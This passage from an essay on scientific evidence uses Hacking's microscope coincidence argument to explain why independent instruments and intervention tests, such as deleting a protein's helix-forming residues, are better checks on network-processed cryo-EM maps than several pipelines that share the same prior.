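A second instrument that works differently can expose errors that reprocessing the same signals would miss. Hacking describes small dots, called dense bodies, that an electron microscope showed in blood platelets. His mentor, Richard Skaer, suspected that the microscope had produced them. Researchers placed slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with lettered squares so that they could examine the same spot with both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The dots appeared in the same arrangement under both, which convinced Skaer that the electron microscope had not produced them.

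The two microscopes rely on almost unrelated physics, so Hacking thought it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both repeatedly produced the same false pattern. Suppose each microscope placed three false dots at random among ten possible positions. There are 120 possible arrangements, so the two patterns would match only once in 120 cases. If both images passed through a network that favoured one arrangement, a match would no longer be surprising, however different the microscopes were.

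In the helix example, if the network-processed map and an unbiased instrument both show the helix, and their errors are independent, belief in the helix rises to 97 per cent. One instrument without the shared prior therefore provides stronger evidence than several pipelines that have it.

Different instruments can still share an error that arises before either records anything. If preparing the platelets had created the dots, both microscopes would have shown them correctly, but the dots would not exist in living blood. To check for this, the laboratory would need to prepare a second sample in another way. Disagreement between instruments can also mislead, because a real structure may be visible with only one method. Hacking notes that dense bodies do not show up under every technique.

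The hardest objection to answer is that some objects are accessible to only one kind of instrument. *Microscopes* suggests another approach, since Hacking stresses that biologists learn what is real by changing a specimen as well as by looking at it. For example, they can inject fluid into one part of a cell and watch the image of that part respond. *Experience generalized* similarly traces an instrument's authority to its physical connection with the object.

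A protein laboratory could test whether a helix in its map is real by making a version of the protein without the stretch of amino acids that should form the helix, then mapping it with the same microscope and the same frozen network. This resembles the omission test for cryo-EM maps, except that the laboratory removes the helix from the molecule itself. If the helix disappears while the rest of the map stays the same, that is good evidence that the first map showed a real helix. Astronomers can't remove part of a black hole, so they have to plant artificial signals in the data or wait for an independent observation.
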